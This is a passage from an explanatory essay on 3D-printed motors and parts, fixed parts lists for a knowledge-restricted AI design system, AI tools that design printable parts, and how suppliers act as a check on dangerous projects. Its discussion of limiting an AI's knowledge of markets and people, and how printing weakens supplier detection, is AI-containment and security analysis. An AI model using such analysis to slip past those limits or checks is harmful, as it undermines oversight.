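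A lens has to be accurate to a fraction of the wavelength of visible light, and that wavelength is about half a micrometre. The plastic layers in Gebre and colleagues' tests were 160 micrometres thick. Clear resin can be printed more accurately, but the surface needs polishing or coating. The optics are a particular problem for a self-copying metal printer, because its laser depends on them.

### Printed motors

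The motor is the most expensive part of many small machines, so printing it would make a large difference. Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, set out to make every part of an ordinary direct-current motor. In this type, current turns coils on a rotor into magnets, which push against permanent magnets in the fixed frame.

The rotor was fairly easy to make. The researchers printed it from a commercial plastic filament filled with iron particles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the permanent magnets from nylon mixed with a powder containing neodymium, a rare-earth metal. A strong pulse of current then magnetised them.

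The coils were the main obstacle. The team tried a copper-filled filament, but a printed track had a resistance of 17 ohms and developed hot spots at 3.4 volts. At the 12 volts their motor needed, it would have given off about twelve times as much heat, and the plastic would have melted. They finally cut ribbons from copper foil with a cutting machine and wound them around the rotor by hand.

The ribbons had to be wide enough not to tear, which left room for only 17 turns on each pole. An earlier rotor with ordinary wire had 95. The effect on the motor's turning force follows from a standard formula:

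`torque = n × B × A × i`

Here `n` is the number of turns, `B` the strength of the magnetic field, `A` the area of the coil and `i` the current. If the rest stays the same, a coil with 17 turns gives less than a fifth of the torque of one with 95. The finished motor ran at up to 700 revolutions per minute, and the researchers call it "too inferior for practical utility". Making it took three kinds of printing and careful assembly by hand.

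To test the other printed parts without printed coils, Ellery and colleagues copied a bought motor and wound the copy with ordinary wire. With a printed rotor, the copy reached 54% of the original's speed when it used printed magnets, and ran faster than the original when it used the original magnets. So the printed iron core worked well, while the printed magnets and especially the printed coils did not. The test covered only one design, a small motor for a model car.

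In *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi-Material Extrusion*, Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García (2026) modified a commercial printer to handle five materials, including a conductive ink. They printed solenoids (coils that act as magnets while current flows), permanent magnets and springs, then assembled them into a linear motor, which moves back and forth instead of turning. It moved at most 318 micrometres, about a third of a millimetre.

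Both groups say theirs is the first fully printed motor of its kind, but whether those claims hold depends largely on whether cutting foil counts as printing. MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* reports that the linear motor took about three hours to print and used about 50 cents' worth of materials. The article compares it favourably with similar experimental and linear motors, but doesn't compare it with a bought motor that could drive a pump. The researchers have not yet printed a rotating motor.

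A group at Georgia Tech has 3D-printed motors and used one to run a water pump. NovaCentrix's *From Printed Stators to Fully 3D-Printed Motors and Robots* reports a peak efficiency of 28.2%, 3.7 times that of earlier printed motors. NovaCentrix sells the silver ink used in the coils, so it has an interest in the result. The researchers did not print the permanent magnets, and they embedded ready-made electronic components.

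The pump introduced earlier, which lifts ten litres of water two metres every minute, shows how useful such a motor might be. Lifting the water takes 3.3 watts, so if 40% of the shaft's power reaches the water, the motor has to deliver 8.2 watts.

| Motor | Efficiency | Power drawn | Heat in the motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech's best printed motor | 28.2% | 29 watts | 21 watts |
| A bought motor, assumed efficiency | 75% | 11 watts | 3 watts |

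The extra electricity would cost very little for a pump on a bench. The heat is a more serious problem, because 21 watts inside a small motor could soften its plastic. The comparison also assumes that the printed motor could deliver 8.2 watts at its best efficiency, which the published figure doesn't establish. Even so, a slow or occasional pump with a printed motor no longer looks as impossible as it did after Ellery and colleagues' experiment.

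Printing individual metal parts of a motor is more promising. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield researchers 3D-printed electric motor could revolutionise the industry* reports that researchers made a stator, the fixed part of a motor, that was 30% lighter without losing torque. Printing allows the use of steel with 6.5% silicon, which wastes less energy than the usual 3% alloy. A Korean team used printing to help build a 500-watt-class prototype, though R&D World notes that the team did not report its efficiency under different conditions, its behaviour when hot or its durability. These projects aim to improve motors, and a company that adopted their methods would still be a motor supplier.

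Printing a whole motor may even require more supply-chain knowledge than buying one. A bought motor is one line in the bill of materials. Ellery and colleagues replaced it with five materials: plain plastic, iron-filled plastic, neodymium powder in nylon, copper foil and an insulating coating. Cañada and colleagues also needed five. Few companies sell some of these materials, so the builder would find them harder to buy than a motor.

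### Drones, printers and raw materials

In a small electric drone, the frame and housing suit printing because they are light, specific to the design and likely to break. The motors, battery, camera, radio and control chips usually come from suppliers. Fraunhofer's housing includes printed wiring, and its developers suggest that printed conductors could also form shielding and charging coils, but the parts needed for flight and imaging would still have to be bought.

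Many of these parts depend on China, which makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells and most of the rare-earth magnets that small, powerful motors need. A motor bought from a local shop may still contain a Chinese magnet. If an export restriction stopped the supply, printing more of the frame would not help. The designer could switch to ferrite magnets, whose materials are cheaper and easier to get, but Ellery and colleagues point out that the motor then has to be larger for the same torque. A larger motor changes the frame, the weight and the battery, so the export restriction would affect the design of the whole drone.

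The printer and its feedstock have to be bought too. Chinese companies make most cheap desktop printers. A small number of large chemical plants make PLA, a common filament plastic, from sugar or starch. Many companies then melt the PLA pellets and draw them into filament, so dozens of brands may get their plastic from the same few plants.

Some printer owners make filament from shampoo bottles and milk jugs with a machine called a RecycleBot. They no longer have to buy filament, but the recycled plastic is less predictable, so somebody has to test each batch. It works best for parts like brackets, which can be made thicker to allow for weak plastic. Small workshops still have to buy metal powder, because making fine, round, clean particles takes industrial equipment.

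A builder who already owns a printer can ignore most of this for a while, because the printer will keep working if its maker closes, and a few spools of filament are enough for many parts. The builder needs suppliers again when the nozzle wears out, a control board fails or the filament runs out. Controls on printers and materials work through this same dependence on suppliers. These supply issues matter to the designer only if they change what the printer can do.

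### A fixed parts list

Printing can't remove the need for motors, bearings and chips, so a developer could give a domain-restricted AI a fixed list of these parts, with dimensions and ratings but no sellers or prices. The list would be part of the task, like the printer's minimum wall thickness.

The list would do for machines some of what Conway's rules did for chips. A short one would also be wasteful, as her rules were, because the nearest part is rarely the ideal one. Suppose the list has to cover motors from 5 to 500 watts, with each entry larger than the last by the same factor:

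`entries = 1 + ln(largest / smallest) / ln(step), rounded up`

If each motor in the list is twice as powerful as the one before, eight entries are enough, but a designer may have to use a motor nearly twice as powerful as necessary. With a factor of 1.25, the list needs 22 entries, and the motor is at most 25% more powerful than necessary. A longer list gives better designs, but somebody has to check more parts, and the system receives more information about the outside world.

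Gearing can let a short list of purchased parts serve more purposes. *WireBend-kit* (2025) describes a machine that feeds, bends and rotates wire, using inexpensive motors of one standard size, NEMA 17, for all three mechanisms. The motor turns in steps of 1.8 degrees. For bending, a transmission reduces this to 0.017 degrees, making each step about 106 times finer. It also makes bending slower, at 15 degrees a second compared with 131 for rotating the wire. A design system with only one motor on its list could also use gearing to trade speed for precision.

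For the water pump, an illustrative list might work like this:

| Part | Entries on the list | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 12 volts; 5, 10, 20 or 40 watts; shaft size, mounting holes and greatest length | Chooses 10 watts for a load of 8.2, and draws the bracket around it |
| Shaft | Steel rod of 5, 6, 8 or 10 mm | Changes its ideal 7.3 mm to 8 |
| Bearing | Bore, outer diameter, width, load and speed for each rod size | Draws the pocket, with ribs if the printer is inaccurate |
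| Shaft seal | Bore, outer diameter, width and pressure | Makes room for it between the bearing and the water |
| Gasket | Rubber sheet of 1, 2 or 3 mm | Provides an outline for the builder to cut |
| Screws | Three diameters in several lengths | Uses four of the same kind |
| Hose | Four inner diameters | Shapes the printed connectors to fit |

Rounding the shaft up from 7.3 to 8 millimetres makes it 20% heavier and 44% stiffer, because stiffness rises with the fourth power of the diameter. On a bench nobody would notice the difference. In an aircraft with thousands of such choices, the extra weight would add up, as Whitney's argument implies.

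The list could partly allow for differences between similar motors by describing a range of them instead of one product. If three makers sell suitable motors with bodies 54, 57 and 60 millimetres long, and the hottest loses 4 watts as heat, the entry would be 60 millimetres and 4 watts. A pump designed for those worst-case values should work with any of the three, so the builder can choose by price and delivery time without asking for a new design. Vibration is harder to treat this way because it also depends on the bracket, so the builder may still have to run a test.

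### What the list reveals

Removing sellers and prices from a parts list doesn't remove all market knowledge. Listing a part implies that somebody sells it. If the list has many small motors and only one large one, a system might infer that small motors are in greater demand. The 12-volt standard reflects the batteries in cars, and the "NEMA" in NEMA 17 refers to an American manufacturers' association. The experiments by Treutlein and colleagues give some reason to expect that a capable system could combine such clues.

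Developers could make the list less informative by replacing names with plain dimensions and keeping only sizes at regular intervals, so that the gaps no longer follow demand. They could also provide the list with each job instead of including it in the training data, then return the system to its saved state. Without this reset, a series of old lists would show which parts had become scarce or disappeared, and when.

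A developer could also test how much the system learns about people and markets from the list by giving it to one copy of the system but not another, asking both the same questions on those subjects, and comparing the answers. If the copy with the list did no better, that would be some evidence that the list was harmless, although the questions might miss what the system had inferred. The result would also depend on the kind of part, since a list of consumer electronics, such as screens, cameras and headphones, would describe human senses and habits in much more detail than a table of bearings.

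### Keeping the list current

Standard screw and bearing sizes stay on sale for decades and come from many makers, while motors change more often and a particular chip may have only one maker. The Snappy's parts list gives its bearing only as a "686", a size code that different manufacturers share, and its screws only as 3-millimetre. A printer described this way can outlast any company that sells kits for it, as happened with RepRapPro, a commercial branch of the RepRap project that closed in January 2016 because the market for cheap printers had become crowded.

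Even a low rate of loss becomes important when a design has many bought parts. If each kind of part has the same chance `p` of disappearing within a year, and there are `n` kinds, the chance of losing at least one is:

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

If each kind of part has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable within a year, a pump with seven kinds has a 30% chance of needing a change in that time, and a machine with a hundred kinds is almost certain to need one. The formula assumes that parts disappear independently, but a shortage of chips or magnets can remove many at once. Printing helps by reducing `n`, the number of kinds of part that must be bought. Part consolidation can reduce it further, as long as the merged pieces were different kinds.

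Someone with the market knowledge that the system lacks has to maintain the list. A technician at a workshop that builds pumps could check a few dozen entries in a day or two, but a list for electronics would need continual checking. On a larger scale, a public body could follow the model of MOSIS by publishing a list, asking sellers whether they support it, and dropping entries that too few of them can supply. It would probably need several lists, since Harley's experience suggests that one drawn up in England might not suit a builder in South Africa.

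A parts seller might offer to maintain the list for free. It would have current stock information, but also a reason to set the dimensions so that only its own motor fitted. The design system could not detect this, because it would have no other products to compare. An engineer who knew the market might notice the unusual mounting holes and question them. Whoever edits the list can also decide what the system can design, since the system can't distinguish a part that nobody sells from one that someone chose to leave out.

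## AI systems that design for printing

Several AI systems already design or adjust parts for 3D printers. These systems give some idea of how much supply-chain knowledge the work takes, although their developers were not trying to build a domain-restricted AI.

AI systems that design for printing fall into two broad types. In one, engineers write rules and physics into a program that calculates a shape. In the other, a language model writes design code or recommends changes, then uses automatic checks to correct its work. A rule-based program contains only what its programmers put into it, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of general text.

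### Noyron and its rocket engines

Noyron, a program from the Dubai company LEAP 71, designs rocket engines. An engineer specifies the performance, such as the thrust, and Noyron calculates the geometry. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* describes a system that works from physics-driven rules and manufacturing constraints, although LEAP 71's name for it, a "Large Computational Engineering Model", makes it sound like a language model. A similar program for water pumps might draw the impeller and the housing from the flow and the height, but somebody would still have to give it the dimensions of a motor.

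The first Noyron engine ran on 14 June 2024 on Airborne Engineering's test stand at Westcott in England. A reporter attended the test for TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test*. LEAP 71 announced that the engine had completed all its tests, including a long burn, and that Noyron had designed it "autonomously without human intervention", according to AM Chronicle's *LEAP 71 hot fires 3D printed liquid fuel rocket engine*.

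That claim needs some qualification. The University of Sheffield gave LEAP 71's co-founder, Josefine Lissner, practical feedback while she was developing the code, and it credits its team's guidance and experience for the engine working the first time. Even if nobody worked on the drawing itself, people who knew about metal printing and rocket engines had helped shape the rules that produced it.

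A second engine needed work from several organisations after its design was finished. It was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. According to Fraunhofer's *From computational design to first-try hot-fire*, Aconity3D printed the engine from a copper alloy, Solukon removed the loose powder, Fraunhofer's laser institute heat-treated the metal, and a Sheffield team prepared the engine for testing. MENews247's *Leap 71 achieves milestone with Aerospike rocket engine test* dates the successful firing at Westcott to 18 December 2024. Fraunhofer has an interest in the story, since it treated the engine and Aconity3D is its spin-off. Somebody had to find these organisations, agree terms with them and put their work in the right order, and none of the accounts credits Noyron with doing so.

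LEAP 71 later tested two larger engines that burn methane. It went from specifications to ignition in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. The company reported that the engine with a conventional nozzle reached its target thrust with a combustion efficiency above 93% (*LEAP 71 tests two 3D printed methane rocket engines in weeks*). In 2026 LEAP 71 exhibited an engine designed to produce ten times the thrust of these two. HBD, a printer maker in Shanghai, printed it in a single build lasting 289 hours, but the report of the exhibition doesn't mention a firing.

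The Exploration Company, a European spacecraft firm, has signed a five-year licence for Noyron but will still put every design through its own verification and testing (3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*).

The engine firings are good evidence that a program can design a demanding printed part from physics and process knowledge. However, a rocket engine suits this approach unusually well. Part consolidation turns nearly all of it into one piece of metal, which leaves few bought-in parts to choose. The valves, sensors and propellant tanks it needs are separate from the printed part.

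### AgentsCAD

Early tests of language models used much simpler shapes. Kumar and Vardhan (2025), in *Generative AI for CAD Automation*, asked GPT-4 to write scripts for FreeCAD, a free program for computer-aided design (CAD). When a script failed, their system sent the error message back to the model and asked for another attempt. Eight of the ten test scripts eventually ran, but five of those eight produced shapes that differed from the request. A gear and a fully constrained frame still failed after 50 attempts.

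Error messages can tell a model that its code is broken, but not that a printer can't make the part. AgentsCAD, from Carnegie Mellon University, tries to fill this gap for filament printers. As George, Keefe and colleagues (2026), in *AgentsCAD*, explain, it starts with a finished part and looks for overhangs too steep to print well. The part arrives as a STEP file, a standard format that describes a solid by its faces and edges. The system then works in stages:

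1. A program lists the type, area, position and tilt of every face. A fixed rule flags the overhangs, so the language model can't miss or invent one at this stage.
2. The program records which faces share an edge. A flat face that meets a cylinder, for example, may be the mouth of a hole.
3. A neural network labels each face as part of a pocket, a slot or some other feature. It learned these labels from a collection of 59,665 parts.
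4. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the description and recommends changes. It must first consider turning the part, then reshaping individual faces, then adding supports. Splitting the part is the last resort.
5. A program makes the changes, and another language model, GPT-4o, looks at pictures of the result from four angles and answers yes-or-no questions about it.

The user receives a new STEP file and a written report. The best version of the labelling network correctly labelled 85% of faces on parts not used in training, compared with 54% for an older type of network given the same inputs.

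George and colleagues demonstrate the whole system on a birdhouse with nine faces and two round holes. Both holes counted as severe overhangs in the original position. Claude tried several orientations, but another component overrode its choice and laid the birdhouse on a different side. One hole then pointed upward and needed no change. The other was still horizontal, so the system made it a teardrop, with a point instead of a rounded top and sides that lean gently enough to print. The final check found no remaining overhangs. GPT-4o could not determine the wall thickness from the pictures.

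In early trials, Claude had to work out rotations from the written description alone and consistently got them wrong. In one case it proposed +45 degrees instead of the correct −30 and confidently stated that the result had no overhangs. These errors disappeared once it could call two small programs that calculated the angles and checked the result. The reliable process knowledge was therefore in ordinary software, and the language model mainly chose between options.

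One birdhouse is very little evidence. George and colleagues mention two test parts but describe only the birdhouse. Their diagram of the process ends with a print, but they report no results from printing.

AgentsCAD also works only on single parts, so it doesn't account for what fits into them. Given the water pump's housing, it might turn the bearing pocket into a teardrop, because a plain list of faces doesn't show that a bearing goes there. The pocket would print well but hold the bearing less securely.

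### An assistant that asks what the part is for

*Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (Du, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes a system from the Colorado School of Mines that takes a part's purpose into account. The user provides a shape and a description in everyday language, such as that the part will sit in a parked car and must not bend in the heat. The system then recommends a plastic, an orientation, printer settings and changes to the design.

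Before the language model does anything, a program measures the shape and scores it in six orientations. The lowest score wins:

`score = 0.58 × support + 0.16 × slenderness + 0.12 × (1 − base contact) + 0.14 × height`

Each term runs from 0 to 1. "Support" is the share of the surface that needs something beneath it, and "base contact" is the share of the part's footprint that touches the plate. If the face resting on the plate needs no support, a plain block measuring 20 by 20 by 100 millimetres scores 0.22 standing up, because it is tall and thin. It scores about 0.04 lying down, so the program lays it flat.

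The score has no term for the weakness between layers, so a part that is easiest to print standing up might get that orientation even if it will snap between them in use. Du and colleagues rely on the language model to account for such factors afterwards.

The system also contains a network of facts about materials, with 347 links between uses, properties, printers and 25 plastics. A language model helped organise these facts from manufacturers' official documents, and experts checked them. The program ranks the plastics by adding points for suiting the task and subtracting points for being hard to print.

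Unlike most researchers in this field, Du and colleagues printed and tested their results. They compared four versions of the system, running 24 trials of each, using four shapes with two tasks per shape. Parts that printed properly then had to pass a test that matched the task. For example, a part meant for a hot car had to spend half an hour at 85°C and bend very little.

| Version | Printed properly, of 24 | Also suited the task |
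|---|---|---|
| Geometry rules only | 12 | 8 |
| Language model only | 9 | 5 |
| Language model and material facts | 0 | 0 |
| Geometry rules, material facts and language model | 18 | 16 |

The third version failed completely because it often left out essential instructions such as the orientation. Material facts could not make up for missing instructions on how to print the shape, but they did improve the choice of plastic. In a separate 40-question test, the language model alone chose the researchers' preferred plastic 37.5% of the time, and the full system chose it 90% of the time.

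These samples are small. By Du and colleagues' uncertainty formula, the true rate of proper prints could be from 55% to 88% for the full system and from 31% to 69% for the geometry rules alone, so the ranges overlap. The researchers also told the full system what had gone wrong in its six failed prints, and its new recommendations all worked. This is evidence that the system can correct a known mistake, but the six failures came from only two of the eight tasks, so it may not do better on new parts.

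The researchers settled the market questions in advance by choosing one commercial printer and allowing only four plastics that they had in the laboratory. This is like the fixed parts lists described in the last section, but for feedstock. The system could rank the plastics by strength and heat resistance without knowing who sold them or what they cost. Even so, some of its process knowledge included product names. One sample report includes an instruction to start with the default profile for "TPU 95A HF", a particular commercial filament.

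### Language models with extra engineering training

Developers can also teach a language model more engineering instead of surrounding it with tools. In *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) did this with three models whose trained parameters are public. The training text came from 1,704 journal articles about 3D printing and related processes. The models first learned to predict the text, then to connect figures with their captions, and finally to answer questions about the figures.

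The researchers tested the models on general knowledge of 3D printing and on tasks such as recognising a defect in a photograph. Extra training raised the score of a model called Gemma 3 on 127 multiple-choice questions from about 88% to 93%, or roughly six more correct answers. Gemma 4, the largest of the three, scored highest on these questions before the extra training, which slightly lowered its score. It had apparently learned much of the subject already. None of the models had to design a part, so the tests provide little evidence of whether they could.

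Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *STEP-LLM*, trained a small language model to produce designs by turning a short description directly into a STEP file. They started with Llama 3.2, a general model, and trained it on 14,396 files with captions written by GPT-4o. A STEP file is hard for a language model to write because each line refers to others that may be hundreds of lines away, so they rearranged the files to put related lines close together. For each new request, they also gave the model an existing file with a similar caption as an example.

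The example turned out to be essential. On 2,056 test descriptions, about 95% of the files opened as valid solids, but when the researchers trained and ran a version without examples, only 13% did. To measure how closely each shape matched the original, they lined the two up and compared points on their surfaces:

`distance = (A + B) / R²`

`A` is the average squared distance from points on the new shape to the nearest points on the original, and `B` is the same in the other direction. `R` measures the original's size as the typical distance of its points from its centre. The median result was 0.53, compared with 3.99 for an earlier system called Text2CAD. After further training that rewarded a close match, the median fell to 0.098, but the share of valid files also fell slightly, to 92%.

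Even 0.098 is a large error for a machine part. If `A` and `B` are equal, the typical gap between the two surfaces is about 22% of `R`, or nearly 7 millimetres when `R` is 30 millimetres. The bearing pocket in the pump must be accurate to within a fraction of a millimetre. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the captions describe shapes in words and seldom specify their dimensions, so the model often had to guess the proportions.

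Shi and colleagues call STEP-LLM's files ready for manufacture, but they didn't print any, and they leave manufacturability checks to future work. One of their sample requests is for a bolt with a hexagonal socket. STEP-LLM can draw something that looks like one, but a builder who wants to buy the bolt needs it to match a standard diameter and thread. Neither the request nor the scoring depends on this catalogue knowledge.

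### Newer general models

General language models have improved quickly at writing design code, and newer models have overtaken those used in most published tests. In *Enhancing Creativity in 3D Generative Design via a TRIZ-Inspired Text-to-CAD Framework*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a chair with four legs and a rectangular backrest, and it wrote a working 302-line script. When they then prompted it with inventive principles drawn from patents, it produced variants that were 4.0% to 14.7% lighter.

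They say the lighter chairs kept their structural integrity, but they checked only that the script ran, that a designer could still edit the dimensions, and that the result was a valid solid. They left simulating loads to later work, so a chair with legs too thin to support a person could have passed.

Engineers are also trying these models on whole machines. MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes a competition in which MIT students explored whether AI assistants could shorten the cycle of designing, building and testing a jet engine. The students were the engineers, so a successful engine would not show how much the models could have done alone.

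RocketSmith, which George and colleagues summarise, comes closer to designing a complete product. It connects AI agents to a design tool, a flight simulator called OpenRocket, and a program that prepares files for a 3D printer. Its developers flew four hobby rockets and recovered two in a condition to fly again. The altitude predictions were at best 84% accurate. OpenRocket includes data on commercial rocket motors, so a system like this can look up a bought-in part in one of its tools. A developer could replace that database with a short fixed list.

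### Who chose the parts

Unlike a printed object, a circuit board mostly connects bought-in parts. In late 2025 the American company Quilter announced that its software had laid out a small computer with 843 components, and that the computer started on the first attempt. Human engineers had supplied the circuit diagram, which specified the components. The software placed them and routed the copper tracks between them. It needed the size and pin positions of every component to do this, but not prices or sellers.

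If Quilter's account is accurate, its result is a much larger test of a fixed parts list than any of the printing projects. It suggests that software can do a lot of difficult design work using catalogue knowledge that people have selected for it. But the people who chose the 843 components were also doing design work, and they had to know what was on sale.

| System | Knowledge used in the design | Who chose the bought-in parts | Physical result |
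|---|---|---|---|
| Noyron | Process | People, for everything outside the printed engine | Printed and fired |
| AgentsCAD | Process | Nobody, since it handles single parts | None reported |
| Du and colleagues' assistant | Process, with basic facts about four plastics | Nobody, but the researchers chose the printer and the plastics | Printed and tested |
| Pak and Barati Farimani's models | No design made | No design made | None |
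| STEP-LLM | Shapes of existing parts | Nobody, since it draws single parts | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's chairs | General knowledge from training | Nobody | Checked in software |
| Quilter | Catalogue, and the board maker's process rules | Human engineers | Board built and started |

No system in the table chose a motor, bearing or seal for a machine that somebody then built. The projects either designed single parts or left the choice to people. They therefore support the claim that printing lets a system design a housing without supplier knowledge, but they don't test that claim on a complete machine like the pump.

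### Unused knowledge and absent knowledge

An AI system can know many facts about suppliers without using them to design a part. When Claude works inside AgentsCAD, it reads about faces, edges and angles, but not about who wants the part or where the plastic comes from. Yet it is the same general model that people use to write business letters and compare products. If someone changed its instructions and asked which companies sell small bearings, it could probably answer without more training.

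The extra training in Pak and Barati Farimani's project didn't remove such knowledge either. Gemma 3 had already been trained on 12 trillion tokens (words, parts of words or pieces of images). The journal articles added about 45 million tokens of text, or one for every 270,000 in the original training. One of the project's tests rewards supplier knowledge by giving half the marks for identifying a 3D printer's name and manufacturer from a picture.

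Stored knowledge can also affect a design when nobody asks for it. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the language model on its own received only the task and the raw shape data, but it still offered generic printing advice, which the researchers think came from its training. In *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2025) consider such knowledge an advantage of language models, because the models can still give plausible answers to requests that their tools don't cover.

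Supply-chain knowledge is a drawback in a restricted system. If a language model designs a pump with an 8-millimetre shaft, it may have calculated that this size gives the right stiffness, or it may have chosen the size because 8-millimetre bearings appear thousands of times in its training text. An auditor can't tell which from the drawing. Drexler's method of keeping a record of everything the system has learned would not help, because the record for this job would contain only the pump's specification. Nobody recorded the text containing the bearing sizes for that purpose.

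A narrow interface still has some value because it keeps information about the current customer and market away from the model and makes the model's work easier to check. But a general model behind such an interface still has the detailed knowledge of human behaviour that Hubinger wanted STEM AI to lack.

A rule-based program comes much closer to having no supply-chain knowledge. Noyron has no table of suppliers unless somebody wrote one into it, and an auditor with access to the code could check. LEAP 71 licenses the program commercially, so outsiders would need its permission. The drawback is that experts must write the rules for each type of machine, and a program with rules for rocket engines can't design a pump until somebody adds the relevant engineering.

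### Could a model without supplier facts design as well?

The systems described here give only indirect evidence. Noyron's engines suggest that a design program can work without a language model's general knowledge when experts have described one kind of product in detail. The geometry rules in Du and colleagues' experiment, which also used no language model, produced half as many suitable parts as the full system. The rules lacked supplier facts, but they also had little ability to interpret the user's request or match a plastic to it, and either of these other weaknesses could explain the difference.

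The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more encouraging, because filtering out one subject did no observed harm to unrelated abilities. But supplier facts are closely related to engineering, so filtering them out might do more harm to engineering ability.

Design files need cleaning as well. A STEP file begins with a header that can name its author, and Shi and colleagues' captions link shapes to everyday objects wherever possible. A developer could delete the headers and write plainer captions. But STEP-LLM started with a general model, so the developer would also have to train a new model from scratch on filtered text.

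A direct test would compare two models of the same size, trained the same way except that one had never seen supplier facts. Both would receive the same physical descriptions of machines, and people would build and test their designs. None of the projects in this section made that comparison.

The researchers could run the test once with a fixed parts list and once without. If the filtered model did worse only without the list, the list would be a good replacement for what the filter removed. If it did worse even with the list, the supplier text probably taught the unfiltered model something about engineering that a table of dimensions and ratings leaves out.

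## How suppliers act as a check, and how printing weakens it

A seller usually learns something about a project when a customer buys a part. If the builder of the water pump asks a seal maker for advice, the maker's engineer will ask what liquid the seal must hold back, how hot it gets and how fast the shaft turns. The engineer needs these answers to recommend a seal, but they also describe the machine. If they don't fit what the customer claims to be building, the engineer can ask more questions, turn down the order or call the authorities.

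A supplier check is any point at which a seller or maker can notice, question, report or refuse an order. A builder who prints a part instead of buying it goes through fewer of these checks. This makes little difference for an ordinary pump but could matter a great deal if the builder is making something dangerous.

### How purchases expose a project

Governments keep lists of goods that have both civil and military uses, and a company needs a licence to export many of them. The company normally names the buyer and the intended use in its application, so an official sees both. In the United States and the European Union, a company may also need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows the item is meant for weapons of mass destruction.

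EU law also requires businesses that sell certain chemicals with a known potential for misuse to report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours.

Sellers keep invoices even for orders that don't make them suspicious. US and EU export rules require companies to keep their records for five years, and an investigator who has found one suspicious order can look for others from the same buyer. Each order may have looked harmless to the company that filled it, but by comparing them the investigator may see clearly what machine the parts are for.

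One well-documented case is the "supergun," an enormous gun that Iraq secretly tried to build in the late 1980s under the name Project Babylon. Iraq ordered components from European engineering companies through intermediaries, who described the parts as petrochemical equipment. In 1988 managers at one British supplier, Walter Somers, became suspicious and contacted Sir Hal Miller, a member of Parliament, who alerted officials. Miller later told the House of Commons that the company had offered either to give up the contract or to continue with it so that the authorities could trace the goods.

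Almost two years passed before customs officers seized a shipment at the English port of Teesport, in April 1990. Much of the order had already left Britain. Authorities elsewhere in Europe then stopped other components. In 1991, Iraq admitted the project to United Nations inspectors. A parliamentary committee and Sir Richard Scott's public inquiry later examined how the British government had handled the warnings.

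The supplier noticed the problem and reported it, but officials were slow to act. The case also can't show how often suppliers notice problems, because a programme whose suppliers suspected nothing may never be discovered.

### A simple model of detection

Suppose a project has `n` suppliers, and each has the same chance `p` of noticing that something is wrong. If they judge independently, the chance that they all miss it is `(1 − p)ⁿ`, so the chance that at least one notices is:

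`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

If `p` is 5%, a project with 40 suppliers has an 87% chance of attracting somebody's attention. If printing cuts the number to 5, the chance falls to 23%. For the water pump, where printing reduced nine suppliers to six, it would fall from 37% to 26%. The 5% is invented, so these percentages only illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates.

The model also assumes that suppliers are a better check than they are. Many sellers never look at an order, especially if a website takes the payment and a warehouse worker packs the box. Suppliers' judgments aren't independent either, because they often hear the same cover story, and if it is convincing, forty companies may accept it as readily as one.

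The suppliers that remain after printing may also differ from those it removed in how much they learn about a machine. A company that moulds plastic covers might learn very little, while the maker of a specialised component might learn a lot. The table shows how much each of these changes matters.

| Assumption | 40 suppliers | 5 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier has a 5% chance of noticing | 87% | 23% |
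| Only one supplier in four looks at orders, and those that look have a 5% chance | 40% | 6% |
| Half the time the cover story convinces everyone; otherwise each supplier has a 10% chance | 49% | 20% |
| The five that remain have a 30% chance each; the other 35 have 5% | 97% | 83% |

The shared cover story reduces detection most when there are many suppliers, because it makes their opinions less independent. In that case, printing lowers detection by 29 percentage points instead of 64.

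In the last row, five well-placed suppliers do nearly as well as the 40 ordinary ones in the first. But the original project also bought from those five, so the fair comparison is with its 97% chance that someone notices. Printing still raises the chance that nobody notices from about 3% to 17%.

Which row is closest to the truth depends on what the builder still has to buy. The pump needs a small motor, a bearing, some screws and other common items, and none of their sellers would have a reason to ask questions. The seller of feedstock learns even less, since the same spool of plastic can become almost anything. A machine that needs a rare or tightly specified component is harder to hide, no matter how much of it the builder prints.

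Noticing a problem also has to lead to action, as the supergun case shows. If only one warning in five leads to action, each supplier's 5% chance of noticing becomes a 1% chance of prompting action. The chance that at least one supplier prompts action is then 33% with 40 suppliers and 5% with five.

### DNA made to order

DNA synthesis is a closer parallel to 3D printing than most manufacturing. A laboratory sends a company a file with a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and posts it back. The same equipment can make a harmless gene or part of a dangerous virus, so the company has to look at the file to know what it is making.

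Most DNA providers compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins, according to *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Gammack, who works for a DNA provider, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if an order matches, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. He complains that companies that skip these checks may win the business. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls the firms that turn a customer's file into a physical product "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".

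DNA is unusually well suited to this kind of check. Any seller can check who a customer is, but a DNA seller can also learn a good deal from the order about what the customer might be making, which a pipette seller can't. The most detailed argument for checking DNA orders is in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have an interest in the subject. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

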